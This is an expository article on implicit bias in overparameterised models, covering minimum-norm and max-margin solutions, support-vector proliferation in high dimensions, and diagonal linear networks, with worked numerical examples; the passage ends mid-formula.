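# Data-dependent implicit bias in overparameterised models

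## What is implicit bias, and in what senses can it depend on the data?

Implicit bias, also called implicit regularisation, is the tendency of a training algorithm to reach some solutions rather than others when many fit the training data equally well and the objective contains no penalty that would separate them. Neural networks often have far more parameters than training examples, and they often do well on new data even though classical statistics gives good reason to expect otherwise. Implicit bias is a leading candidate for explaining this, because the algorithm may tend towards solutions that predict well.

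Researchers say that an algorithm "prefers" or "selects" a solution as shorthand for a regularity in which solutions the algorithm reaches. Whether this regularity depends on the training data is ambiguous, as is easiest to see in a model small enough to solve by hand.

### Models with more weights than examples

A model is a formula that turns an input, such as a list of facts about a house, into a prediction, such as its price. The formula contains adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. The training data are n examples, each consisting of an input and a label, which is the answer the model should give. A loss function scores one prediction against one label. For example, squared loss is the square of the difference between them. The training loss is the sum of these scores over all the examples, so it depends on both the data and the loss function.

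A model is overparameterised when it has enough weights that many different settings of them fit the training data exactly. These settings are called interpolating solutions, and they also fit any noise in the labels. The squared training loss is zero at all of them, so it cannot be used to choose between them.

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) describes an image classifier with about 1.65 million weights, trained on the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR10, a standard collection in ten classes. With no explicit regularisation, it correctly labelled every training picture and 85.75% of the test pictures. When the training labels were random, the same network again fitted all of them, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, about what guessing would give. A network this flexible can presumably also fit the true training labels while getting new pictures wrong,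 so the fit alone does not explain its accuracy on the test pictures. Two years earlier, *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (2014) had suggested that something other than network size controls the complexity of such models, possibly an implicit tendency towards small weights.

The standard training method is gradient descent. It starts from some setting of the weights and computes the gradient, the list of slopes of the training loss with respect to each weight. It then subtracts the gradient times a small step size from the weights, and repeats. As the step size shrinks towards zero, gradient descent becomes gradient flow, in which the weights w move along a smooth curve with velocity dw/dt equal to minus the gradient. Many theorems about implicit bias concern gradient flow because it is often easier to analyse, as Vardi (2022) remarks in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*.

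### Linear regression from a zero start

In linear regression, the prediction for an input x is the inner product w·x, the sum of x's entries, each multiplied by its own weight. Suppose we have n examples and d weights, with n smaller than d. Let X be the input matrix, whose rows are the inputs, and let y be the vector of labels. A weight vector w fits the data perfectly when Xw = y. This is a system of n equations in d unknowns, so it has infinitely many solutions if no input is a linear combination of the others.

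Take half the squared loss, so that a factor of 2 drops out. The gradient of the training loss is then

Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ = Xᵀ(Xw − y).

Each gradient is a sum of the training input vectors, each scaled by the current error on its example. If training starts at w = 0, each step adds another such sum, so the weights stay in the span of the inputs, the set of all vectors formed by scaling and adding them. At every point in training, w = Xᵀα for some list α of n coefficients.

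Now suppose training reaches an exact fit. Then Xw = y and w = Xᵀα both hold, which gives XXᵀα = y. The n-by-n matrix XXᵀ is the Gram matrix, the table of inner products between training inputs. It has an inverse when the inputs are linearly independent, so there is only one possible α and only one possible end point:

w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

This is the minimum-norm solution, the weight vector w with the smallest Euclidean length among those that interpolate the data. Any other solution has the form w + z, with z nonzero. Both fit the data, so Xz = 0, which means that z is perpendicular to every training input and therefore to w, which is a weighted sum of those inputs. By Pythagoras, the squared length of w + z is the squared length of w plus that of z, so every other solution is longer.

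The argument shows where training ends if it reaches a fit, but not whether it reaches one. Zhao (2026) therefore treats the two questions separately in *From Approximation to Emergence*. Convergence is easy to prove for linear regression. Under gradient flow, the error vector r = Xw − y obeys dr/dt = −XXᵀr, so it shrinks to zero exponentially fast when the Gram matrix XXᵀ is invertible. For nonlinear networks, proving convergence can be hard.

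Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, point out that the conclusion holds for any step sizes that lead to a fit, and for updates that use a random subset of the examples at each step. It also holds for any loss function with a single finite minimum at the correct label, since the gradient is still a weighted sum of inputs. Momentum, which adds part of the previous step to the current one, does not change the result if training starts at zero. The starting point does matter, because gradient descent reaches the interpolating solution nearest to it.

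Suppose the true weights are (3, 1) and there is a single noiseless observation. If the input is (1, 2), its label is 3 + 2 = 5, and every weight vector on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent goes from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1), then to (0.75, 1.5). Each step moves in the direction of the input and halves the remaining error. The weights converge to (1, 2), whose squared distance from the true weights is 2² + 1² = 5.

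If the input is (2, 1) instead, the label is 7, the fitting line is 2w₁ + w₂ = 7, and the limit is (2.8, 1.4). The squared distance from the true weights is 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.2, smaller by a factor of 25. The model, loss function, algorithm, target and input length are the same in both cases, and only the direction of the input differs. Training can recover only the part of the true weight vector (3, 1) that lies along the input. This vector makes an angle of 45 degrees with (1, 2) but only about 8 degrees with (2, 1).

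### The same preference with different solutions to choose from

In this example, the implicit bias depended on the data in the sense that the end point moved when the input changed. The new input gave a different line of fitting solutions, and the two lines have different shortest vectors. But the preference was for the shortest weight vector both times. The formula for the end point contains X and y, but the end point minimises the length of w, which is defined without reference to either.

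The length of w is a data-independent regulariser. Such a regulariser is a fixed function of the weights, and possibly of the starting point, that the limit of training minimises among all fitting solutions, whatever the dataset. Much of the research on implicit bias has been a search for these functions. Gunasekar and colleagues found them for mirror descent, a family of algorithms that generalises gradient descent by measuring step size differently. On any dataset that the linear model can fit, if mirror descent reaches a fit, the algorithm ends at the fitting solution closest to the start by the matching measure of distance.

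Another example is classification with yes-or-no labels, where training often uses logistic loss. This loss approaches zero as the model becomes more confident in the correct labels, but never reaches it. When a linear model can separate the two classes, its weights therefore grow without limit and only their direction converges. Vardi's survey recounts the standard result that under gradient flow this direction is the max-margin solution, the separating direction that keeps the nearest training point as far as possible from the decision boundary. The rule is the same for every separable dataset, although the data determine which points are nearest.

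One can also hold the data fixed and change the preference. Zhao works through the line x₁ + 2x₂ = 1, where the x's are now the weights. The shortest vector on this line is (1/5, 2/5), and ordinary gradient flow from zero reaches it. Among vectors on the line with no negative entries, the one with the smallest sum of entries is (0, 1/2), which ignores the first coordinate. Gradient flow on the square roots of the weights, from a very small positive start, tends towards this second solution. The end point in these models therefore depends on the data, which determine the set of solutions, and on the algorithm and the way the model is written, which together determine the rule for choosing from that set.

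### Whether the preferred solution predicts well

A second claim is that the same fixed preference can lead to good outcomes for some input distributions and poor ones for others. Zhao warns against taking the term "implicit regularisation" to imply good predictions, and the toy example shows why.

The preference for short weights can give perfect or mediocre predictions, depending on which inputs occur. Suppose the true weights are still (3, 1) and the model trains on one noiseless example, as before. If every input is a multiple of (1, 2), training ends at (1, 2), well away from the true weights. Every future prediction is still exactly right, because both weight vectors give 5 on the input (1, 2) and therefore agree on all its multiples. Now suppose instead that the two coordinates of each input are independent draws from a bell curve with mean zero and variance one. The training input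 then points in a random direction. The true weights have squared length 10, and the minimum-norm solution captures half of that on average. Its predictions have an average squared error of 5, compared with 10 for a model that always answers zero.

Much the same happens in realistic dimensions. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) showed that for minimum-norm linear regression with noisy labels, near-optimal prediction depends on how the variance of the inputs is spread over different directions. Other preferences can be sensitive to finer details. Earlier work had found that the interpolating solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights can predict well when the inputs are Gaussian (bell-curve distributed). *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) proved that when each input coordinate takes only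 two values, plus or minus a constant, this solution's excess error can instead grow with the logarithm of the number of examples, even though such inputs are very well behaved.

A single implicit bias is therefore unlikely to be best for all purposes. Varma and Hassibi (2025), in *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression*, derived the lowest error that a broad class of preferences can achieve with Gaussian inputs. That error depends on the covariance of the inputs, the noise in the labels, the ratio of weights to examples and the distribution of the true weights.

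Smaller weights also do not guarantee a lower test error. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* includes a test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The minimum-norm solution on raw pixels had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. After a wavelet transform, which re-expresses the images in terms of local patterns, the norm rose to about 390 and the error fell to 0.6%.

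### When the preference itself changes

The third and strongest claim is that the rule for choosing among fitting solutions itself varies with the inputs, so that no data-independent regulariser exists. Two training problems would show this if they shared two perfect solutions and training from the same start reached one of them in the first problem and the other in the second. A change in the end point alone is not enough, as the example with (1, 2) and (2, 1) shows.

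Dauber, Feder and colleagues (2020), in *Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?*, built such a pair of problems. In the first, the perfect solutions form a horizontal line in the plane at height 1, and gradient descent from the origin goes straight up to the nearest one, (0, 1). In the second, the perfect solutions are only the right half of that line, starting at (0, 1), and the loss is skewed so that its gradients push the weights sideways as well as upwards. Descent then ends some way to the right of (0, 1). Both end points are perfect solutions in both problems, so a fixed regulariser that explained both results would have to assign them the same value. This rules out any function with a single lowest point on each line segment, such as distance from the origin, because some point between the two would have a lower value and is also a perfect solution. Dauber and colleagues extended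 the construction to rule out every regulariser that meets some mild conditions, including that it is not constant away from the origin.

Linear regression passes this test. The input (1, 2) with label 5 and the input (2, 4) with label 10 define the same line of solutions, and training from zero weights ends at (1, 2) for both. Neural networks can fail it. A ReLU neuron is a linear model whose negative outputs are set to zero. Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, proved that no informative function of the weights describes the bias of even a single such neuron.

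Implicit bias can depend on the starting point and the path of training as well as on the data. Adam, a widely used optimiser, rescales the step for each weight according to a running average of recent squared gradients. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, studied it on classification problems with common step-size schedules, including a constant step size in networks of more than two layers. For the narrowest deep linear networks, they found that every candidate regulariser is constant and so favours no solution over another. Even on a fixed dataset, the direction in which the weights settle can vary continuously with the starting point. Gronich and Vardi could still describe the outcome as favouring a large margin, if the measure of length gives each weight its own importance. These importances depend on the path that training took, so they can be found only by following it.

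If a regulariser may depend on the data, there is always one that training minimises. Vardi and Shamir construct it in a footnote by assigning 0 to the weights that training returns on the given dataset and 1 to all other weights. Training minimises this regulariser on every dataset, whether the algorithm is excellent or useless. The regulariser predicts nothing, because one has to run the training to find out what it is.

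Letting the regulariser use the inputs but not the labels does not help. An interpolating solution reproduces the labels, so anyone who has the inputs and the weights can compute the labels, and the same construction still works. The restriction must instead limit how complicated the dependence on the data can be. Vardi and Shamir therefore suggest looking for regularisers that depend on the data "in some simple way", without defining what counts as simple.

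Dauber and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which the regulariser may depend on the distribution that produces the examples but not on the particular sample. This excludes the trivial recipe. For the regulariser to explain good predictions, they also required that any weight setting that does at least as well as the algorithm's output on both training loss and regulariser should predict well, without any further facts about the problem. They then constructed a problem on which stochastic gradient descent, which uses one random example per step, provably learns, but for which no regulariser meets this standard. The result shows that an algorithm can have a bias and predict well without the bias being sufficient to explain why. Because the problem is artificial, the result does not show that explanations of this kind fail for ordinary networks.

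Empirical work can also fix the form of the regulariser in advance. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, choose a family of penalties with a few unknown constants and estimate the constants from the gradients of a trained network. They then remove the feature they are studying, such as early stopping, add the estimated penalty to the objective, and retrain. If the new weights match the old ones, the penalty reproduces the feature's effect on that training set. They caution that a close match between gradients does not establish this on its own, so the retraining is needed.

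Some data-dependent descriptions are informative by these standards. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that for one or two ReLU neurons and inputs of sufficiently high dimension, gradient descent ends close to, but not exactly at, the minimum-norm solution. That solution is the linear fit with the smallest norm to a subset of the training examples, and that subset can depend on the data.

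## In a linear model, when does the input matrix decide whether the loss function matters?

With squared loss, a linear model trained from zero weights converges to the minimum-norm solution. With logistic loss and separable classes, its weights converge in direction to the max-margin solution. Whether the two losses produce the same classifier depends on the data, and for some input matrices the classifiers are the same whatever the labels.

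### Why logistic loss leads to the largest margin

Suppose every label y is +1 or −1 and the model predicts the sign of w·x. Training example i has score s = yᵢ(w·xᵢ), which is positive when the model classifies it correctly. Its logistic loss is log(1 + e⁻ˢ).

The data are separable when some weight vector w* has a positive inner product with yᵢxᵢ for every example i. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) begins by showing that the weights cannot converge to finite values in this case. Each step of gradient descent adds a positive multiple of every yᵢxᵢ, so the step also has a positive inner product with w* and is never zero at finite weights. If the step size is small enough, the training loss therefore tends to zero and the length of w tends to infinity.

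Multiplying w by a positive number doesn't change any predicted class, so only the direction of w matters for classification. An example's margin is its distance from the decision boundary, which equals its score s divided by the length of w. When scores are large, the coefficient of yᵢxᵢ in each step is nearly proportional to e⁻ˢ. If w has length 10 and two examples have margins of 1 and 2, their scores are 10 and 20, so the nearer example's coefficient is about e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 times as large. This ratio rises as w grows.

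In the long run almost all of the growth in w comes from the examples nearest the boundary, the support vectors. The starting weights and the early steps are finite, so they become negligible. The limiting direction is a sum of the vectors yᵢxᵢ, with no negative coefficients and with zeros for every example that is not a support vector. This property identifies the solution of a standard problem:

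minimise |w|² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i.

With the lowest score fixed at 1, the margin is 1/|w|, so the shortest weight vector has the largest margin. This vector is the max-margin solution, also known as the hard-margin support vector machine.

The weights approach this direction slowly. Take a single example with x = 1 and y = 1, and replace logistic loss by e⁻ʷ, which it resembles at large scores. Gradient flow gives dw/dt = e⁻ʷ, so eʷ grows in proportion to time and w grows like log t. Soudry and colleagues proved that in general

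w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the max-margin solution and the remainder ρ(t) is bounded for almost every dataset. After division by the length of w, the error in direction shrinks like 1/log t, while the training loss shrinks like 1/t. Halving the error in direction thus takes roughly the square of the number of steps: a million where a thousand had been enough before.

The limit does not depend on the starting point, unlike the limit for squared loss. It does not depend on the step size either. Soudry and colleagues assumed a small step size, but *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) extended the result to any constant step size, including those large enough to make the training loss rise and fall.

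Because the weights keep growing, any held-out example that the max-margin classifier gets wrong receives an ever more negative score, and its loss rises like log t. The average loss on held-out data can therefore rise while the proportion of mistakes falls. Soudry and colleagues saw this pattern in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR10. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 and the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. However, nearly all of the improvement came before the training error reached zero, so the experiment is weak evidence that the late, slow growth of the margin helps.

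Bao (2026), in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, argues that the max-margin direction is relevant to training runs of ordinary length, despite the logarithmic rate. In simulations, the weights turned most of the way to the max-margin direction early on, long before their length had stopped growing noticeably. Bao proved that gradient descent reaches a rough alignment quickly, but the guarantee covers only moderate accuracy. If the inputs have length at most 1 and the margin is γ, the guaranteed cosine of the angle between the two directions is typically about √γ, which gives an angle of about 60 degrees for a margin of 0.25.

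Changing the algorithm can also speed up convergence to the max-margin direction. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026) lists the known rates for the gap between the current margin and the best one after t steps: 1/log t for plain gradient descent, 1/t for normalised gradient descent, and (log t)/t² for an accelerated method. Normalised gradient descent rescales its steps so that they do not shrink as the loss falls. All three methods converge to the same Euclidean max-margin direction, whereas some versions of Adam maximise a margin based on a different measure of length.

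### When squared loss gives the same direction

Squared loss can also be used for classification, by treating the labels +1 and −1 as numbers to fit. If the inputs are linearly independent, training from zero then ends at the solution of

minimise |w|² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ) = 1 for every i.

The minimum-norm problem differs from the max-margin problem only in requiring every score to equal 1 rather than be at least 1. Under squared loss, a score of 2 has an error of 1, while logistic loss is lower at a score of 2 than at a score of 1. The two solutions are therefore the same if and only if the max-margin solution gives every example a score of 1, which makes every training point a support vector. Otherwise even their directions differ, because the minimum-norm solution gives all examples equal scores and rescaling it keeps them equal.

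Hsu, Muthukumar and Xu (2020), in *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions*, turned this into a test that needs no optimisation. The minimum-norm solution is a weighted sum of the inputs with coefficients β = (XXᵀ)⁻¹y. Every training point is a support vector if and only if

yᵢβᵢ > 0 for every i.

The reason lies in the signs of the coefficients. Logistic loss only ever adds positive multiples of yᵢxᵢ, so from a zero start it can never reach a weight vector that requires subtracting one. Squared loss can subtract, and does so when an example's score would otherwise be above 1. If the minimum-norm solution happens to need no subtraction, it satisfies all the conditions for the max-margin solution as well. (In the borderline case where some coefficients are zero and none of the yᵢβᵢ is negative, the solutions still coincide. Hsu and colleagues use the strict inequality because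 they count an example as a support vector only if its coefficient is nonzero.)

Let two training examples have inputs (1, 0) and (0.5, 1), both with label +1. The Gram matrix XXᵀ has rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.25), and its inverse has rows (1.25, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1). Multiplying the inverse by y = (1, 1) gives β = (0.75, 0.5). Both entries are positive, so the two losses lead to solutions in the same direction. The shared direction is that of 0.75 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0.5, 1) = (1, 0.5), which gives both examples a score of 1.

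If the second input is instead (2, 1), the inverse of the Gram matrix has rows (5, −2) and (−2, 1), so β = (3, −1), and the test fails on the second example. The minimum-norm solution is 3 × (1, 0) − (2, 1) = (1, −1). The max-margin solution is (1, 0), which gives the first example a score of 1 and the second a score of 2. No shorter vector works, because the first example requires w₁ to be at least 1. The two solutions point 45 degrees apart, so they classify some new inputs differently. For example, the model trained with logistic loss classifies (1, 2) as positive, and the one trained with squared loss classifies it as negative.

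Hsu and colleagues also give an equivalent test that is easier to interpret. All training points are support vectors if and only if, whenever one example is left out and the minimum-norm solution is fitted to the rest, the left-out example's score is below 1. In the case that failed, the fit to (1, 0) alone is the weight vector (1, 0), which gives (2, 1) a score of 2. Logistic loss in effect ignores the second example in the long run, while squared loss has to bring its score down to 1. *New Equivalences Between Interpolation and SVMs* (2023) restates the test for kernel methods, which are linear models in a transformed, possibly infinite-dimensional input space.

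The test also depends on the labels. If the second example, (2, 1), has label −1 instead, then β = (7, −3). Both products yᵢβᵢ are now positive, and both losses lead to the direction (1, −3). The input matrix alone guarantees that the losses agree only if the test succeeds for every possible labelling. This happens exactly when the diagonal entry in each row of (XXᵀ)⁻¹ is larger than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries, as can be seen by writing out yᵢβᵢ and choosing the worst signs. The inputs (1, 0) and (0.5, 1) satisfy this condition. The inputs (1, 0) and (2, 1) do not, because the second row of their (XXᵀ)⁻¹ has 1 on the diagonal and −2 beside it.

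### Losses without an exponential tail

The same test works for every loss in a family called exponentially tailed, which includes logistic loss and e⁻ˢ. Losses that fall more slowly as the score s rises, for example like a power of 1/s, generally do not lead to the max-margin solution. Lai and Muthukumar (2023), in *General Loss Functions Lead to (Approximate) Interpolation in High Dimensions*, found that the condition for exact agreement with squared loss is much stricter for these losses. The label vector y must be an eigenvector of XXᵀ, meaning that XXᵀy is a multiple of y.

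The difference comes from how the loss responds to small gaps between scores. Agreement with the minimum-norm solution requires all scores to be equal in the limit, relative to their size. With an exponential tail, two scores can differ by a constant amount as both grow, which is enough to give the examples different coefficients. With a power-law tail, a constant gap stops mattering as the scores grow, so all examples have coefficients of equal size and β has to be proportional to y. Even the first pair of inputs above fails this stricter condition, because XXᵀ sends (1, 1) to (1.5, 1.75). A loss with a power-law tail would lead to a direction slightly different from (1, 0.5).

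Lai and Muthukumar also proved that when XXᵀ is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, a broad class of convex losses leads to approximately the same direction as squared loss.

### Why high-dimensional inputs usually pass the test

If the inputs are perpendicular and have equal length, XXᵀ is a multiple of the identity. Then β is a positive multiple of y, and the test succeeds for any labels. Random inputs in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length. When the d coordinates of each input are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one, the squared length of an input is about d, while the inner product of two different inputs is typically about √d in size.

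With n examples, however, many small inner products add up. The leave-one-out test gives a rough estimate of how large d must be. Since XXᵀ is close to d times the identity, the minimum-norm fit to the other examples is close to their sum, each multiplied by its label and divided by d. Its score on the example left out is a sum of about n random terms, each of size about 1/√d, so the score behaves like a bell curve with standard deviation √(n/d). The test requires all n of these scores to be below 1. The largest of n draws from a standard bell curve is about √(2 ln n), so the test should succeed when √(2 ln n) × √(n/d) is below 1, or

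d > 2n ln n.

Researchers proved this threshold in stages. Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2020), in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes*, proved that if d > 10n ln n + n − 1, then for any fixed labels every training point is a support vector with probability at least 1 − 2/n. For 1,000 examples, this requires about 70,000 dimensions. Hsu and colleagues showed that if d grows only in proportion to n, the probability that some training point is not a support vector does not go to zero. Ardeshir, Sanford and Hsu (2021), in *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features*, showed that growth of order n log n is necessary. They also showed that for these Gaussian inputs, the probability that every training point is a support vector switches from nearly 0 to nearly 1 around d = 2n ln n, which is about 13,800 for 1,000 examples.

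Having many more weights than examples is therefore not quite enough to make the two solutions agree exactly. Hsu and colleagues quote an older formula from statistical physics for the fraction of training points that are support vectors when d is a fixed, large multiple of n. When d = 10n, the formula gives about 99.8%. In a large dataset, a few points will still not be support vectors, and one such point is enough to make the two solutions differ.

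The Gaussian assumption seems less important. Ardeshir and colleagues simulated inputs from six distributions, some of them discrete or skewed, with 400 random datasets for each combination of n and d. The transition looked to be in the same place for all six. But all six had independent coordinates with equal variances, which is rare in real inputs.

When variances are unequal, the number of weights is a poor guide. Hsu and colleagues use two measures of effective dimension instead. Let λ₁, …, λ_d be the variances of the inputs along the different coordinates. Then

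d₂ = (Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ² and d∞ = Σλⱼ / max λⱼ.

Both d₂ and d∞ equal d when all the variances are equal. If a single direction carries half of the total variance, d∞ is only 2, however many weights the model has. Hsu and colleagues proved that, for independent coordinates without heavy tails, every training point is a support vector with high probability when d₂ is much larger than n and d∞ is much larger than n log n. The result allows each label to depend on its own input, with or without noise.

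For Gaussian inputs, the earlier condition of Muthukumar and colleagues was much more demanding, requiring d₂ well above n² log n and d∞ well above n^1.5 log n. But it guarantees agreement for all 2ⁿ labellings of the same inputs at once, while the newer theorem concerns one set of labels. The older result therefore comes closer to showing that the input matrix alone decides whether the loss function matters.

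An experiment in both papers shows how much the spread of variance matters. The model fitted 32 points using more than 16,000 sine and cosine features, and the experiment varied only how quickly the feature weights fell with frequency. With a slow fall, the analogues of d₂ and d∞ were about 108 and 22, and all 32 points were support vectors. With a fast fall, they were about 3.2 and 2.2, only 18 points were support vectors, and the two fitted curves were visibly different. In the first case, all the points were support vectors even though d∞ was smaller than n, so the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary, at least for regularly spaced inputs like these.

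These thresholds apply to solutions that minimise the Euclidean length of the weight vector. Ardeshir and colleagues asked the same question about solutions that minimise the sum of the weights' absolute values, subject to the same equalities or inequalities. Their simulations suggest that the two solutions then need far more dimensions to agree, and they could not rule out a number that grows exponentially with n.

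### When no boundary separates the classes

If the inputs are linearly independent, every set of labels has a weight vector that fits it exactly, so the data are always separable. Data can be non-separable only when the inputs are linearly dependent, such as when there are more examples than weights or the same input occurs with both labels. *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2018) showed that on non-separable data, gradient descent on logistic loss combines two kinds of behaviour.

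They divide the examples into two groups. An example belongs to the separable group if some weight vector gives it a positive score without giving any other example a negative score. In the remaining group, any weight vector that gets one example right gets another wrong. Growing without limit along such a vector would make the training loss infinite, so this group has a finite best fit, the offset v. It lies in the span S of the remaining group's inputs. The separable group fixes a direction u perpendicular to S, which is the max-margin direction for the parts of its examples that are perpendicular to S. Gradient descent from zero approaches the ray

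v + r·u, with r growing like log t.

For instance, suppose the input (0, 1) occurs three times, twice with label +1 and once with label −1, and the input (1, 5) occurs once with label +1. The three conflicting examples span the vertical axis. Their best fit gives the positive class a probability of 2/3, which logistic loss achieves at a vertical weight of ln 2, or about 0.69. The part of (1, 5) perpendicular to that axis is (1, 0), so the weights approach (r, 0.69), with r growing without limit. If (1, 5) were the only example, the weights would grow in the direction (1, 5). The conflicting examples therefore turn the limiting direction by almost 80 degrees, from nearly vertical to horizontal, even though they contribute nothing to the growth.

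Squared loss has a single finite minimum on these four examples, at (−2/3, 1/3). The first weight is negative because the second weight contributes 5/3 to the score of (1, 5), and the first has to bring that score down to 1. Models trained with the two losses therefore assign a new input (1, 0) to opposite classes.

The division into groups depends on the labels as well as the inputs. If the one negative label here were positive, all four examples would be separable, there would be no finite offset, and the max-margin direction would be (0, 1), perpendicular to the previous one.

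The offset and the direction also converge at different speeds. With step sizes that shrink like 1/√t, Ji and Telgarsky bounded the squared error in the offset by a multiple of (ln t)²/√t, and in the direction by a multiple of (ln ln t)/(ln t), which falls far more slowly. They also proved that the weights stay close to those that minimise the training loss among all weight vectors of the same length or shorter. Gradient descent on logistic loss thus behaves much like training with an explicit limit on the length of the weights that gradually relaxes.

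If the separable group is empty and the inputs span the whole space, there is only one minimum, so implicit bias plays no part in selecting it. Gradient descent also no longer works with every constant step size. *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression* (2025) explains that the minimum is now at finite weights, and that gradient descent can converge to it only if the step size is below a threshold set by the curvature of the training loss there.

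## How do the inputs shape the bias when a linear model is built from products of weights?

A linear model can also be trained with each weight written as a combination of products of other numbers. The model can represent the same predictions as before, but gradient descent reaches different solutions. If each weight has its own factors, the bias under gradient flow is still a fixed function of the weights and the starting point. With finite steps or random subsets of the examples, the bias also depends on the inputs. If the weights share factors, as in matrix factorisation, the bias can depend on the data even under gradient flow.

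### From squared weights to a new regulariser

The simplest such model is the diagonal linear network. It predicts β·x, where the effective weights are

βⱼ = uⱼ² − vⱼ²

and training adjusts u and v. The name refers to a two-layer network with diagonal weight matrices, in which each input coordinate has its own path to the output. The subtraction lets βⱼ be negative. Suppose every uⱼ and vⱼ starts at the same positive number α. Then β starts at zero whatever α is. (If u and v themselves started at zero, the gradient would be zero and training would never move.)

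Let g = Xᵀ(Xβ − y), the gradient of half the squared training loss with respect to β. By the chain rule, gradient flow gives

duⱼ/dt = −2gⱼuⱼ and dvⱼ/dt = 2gⱼvⱼ.

One of the two numbers grows at the same relative rate as the other shrinks, so their product uⱼvⱼ stays at α². Write Gⱼ for minus the integral of gⱼ over time. Then uⱼ = α exp(2Gⱼ) and vⱼ = α exp(−2Gⱼ), so

βⱼ = 2α² sinh(4Gⱼ), or equivalently arcsinh(βⱼ/2α²) = 4Gⱼ.

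Differentiating the second form shows that arcsinh(βⱼ/2α²) changes at rate −4gⱼ. Under ordinary gradient flow on β, βⱼ would instead change at a rate proportional to −gⱼ. Gradient flow on u and v therefore makes β follow mirror flow, the small-step limit of mirror descent.

The vector G is a weighted sum of the training inputs, because g is one at every moment. If training reaches an exact fit, then Xβ = y and arcsinh(β/2α²) = Xᵀν for some list ν of n coefficients. These are the conditions for minimising, among all interpolating solutions, a function whose slope in βⱼ is arcsinh(βⱼ/2α²). Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, derived this function, called the potential:

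Q(β) = α² Σⱼ q(βⱼ/α²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2).

q(z) is about z²/4 for small z and about |z| ln|z| for large z. A large α therefore makes Q nearly proportional to the sum of the squared weights, so training selects the solution with the smallest Euclidean length, or ℓ2 norm. A very small α makes Q nearly proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, the ℓ1 norm, which favours solutions with many zeros.

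In the earlier example of a single input (1, 2) with label 5, the solution with the smallest ℓ2 norm is (1, 2) and the one with the smallest ℓ1 norm is (0, 2.5). The conditions above give a solution between these two, with β₁ = 2α² sinh(s) and β₂ = 2α² sinh(2s), where s is chosen to fit the label. This solution is about (0.92, 2.04) for α = 1, (0.16, 2.42) for α = 0.1 and (0.02, 2.49) for α = 0.01.

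How small α must be depends on the input. By the same equations, for an input (1, a) with a > 1, β₁ shrinks like α^(2 − 2/a). When a = 2, dividing α by ten divides β₁ by about ten. When a = 1.1, the two coordinates are almost equally useful, and α must be about 300,000 times smaller to divide β₁ by ten. Woodworth and colleagues found more generally that a moderately large α is enough to approximate the ℓ2 solution, but some problems need an exponentially small α to approximate the ℓ1 solution.

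The difference can greatly affect prediction. Woodworth and colleagues note that if only r of the d true weights are nonzero and the inputs are Gaussian, the ℓ1 solution predicts well from on the order of r log d examples, whereas the ℓ2 solution needs on the order of d.

For a given α, the regulariser Q is the same function for every dataset. Under gradient flow, the inputs affect only which solutions are available and how much their values of Q differ.

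### Unequal starting sizes

If each coordinate starts at its own size αⱼ, the potential has αⱼ in place of α in the jth term. For very small starting sizes, it is then nearly proportional to

Σⱼ ln(1/αⱼ) |βⱼ|.

This is a weighted ℓ1 norm, in which a coordinate that starts smaller has a larger weight. Suppose that α₁ = 0.1 and α₂ = 0.001 in the example. The second logarithm is then three times the first, so in units of the first logarithm, the norm is 7.5 for (0, 2.5) and 5 for (5, 0). Solving the exact equations gives about (4.58, 0.21), whereas equal starting sizes of 0.1 gave (0.16, 2.42) on the same data. The model now relies mainly on the first coordinate instead of the second.

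The difference disappears if all the starting sizes shrink towards zero in fixed proportion, because the ratio of the logarithms then tends to 1. It persists if some shrink at a faster rate than others. In a two-layer network where βⱼ is the product of one weight from each layer, *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) showed that starting one layer much larger than the other moves the bias towards ℓ2, even if the overall scale is small.

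### How random examples change the effective start

Under gradient flow, uⱼvⱼ stays constant, and this constant is the αⱼ² in the potential. Finite steps shrink it, because each step multiplies uⱼ by 1 − cⱼ and vⱼ by 1 + cⱼ, and so multiplies their product by 1 − cⱼ². Here cⱼ is proportional to the step size times the current slope in βⱼ. Halving the step size about doubles the number of steps but cuts the reduction per step to about a quarter, so the total reduction roughly halves, and it vanishes in the limit of gradient flow. At realistic step sizes, training ends approximately where gradient flow would have ended from a smaller initialisation.

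Stochastic gradient descent does not average the slopes over the examples within a step. Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, modelled it as a continuous random process with matching noise. They proved that for small enough step sizes γ, the process converges with high probability to the interpolating solution that minimises the same potential, but with α replaced by the effective starting size

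α_∞ = α exp(−2γ diag(XᵀX/n) ∫ L dt),

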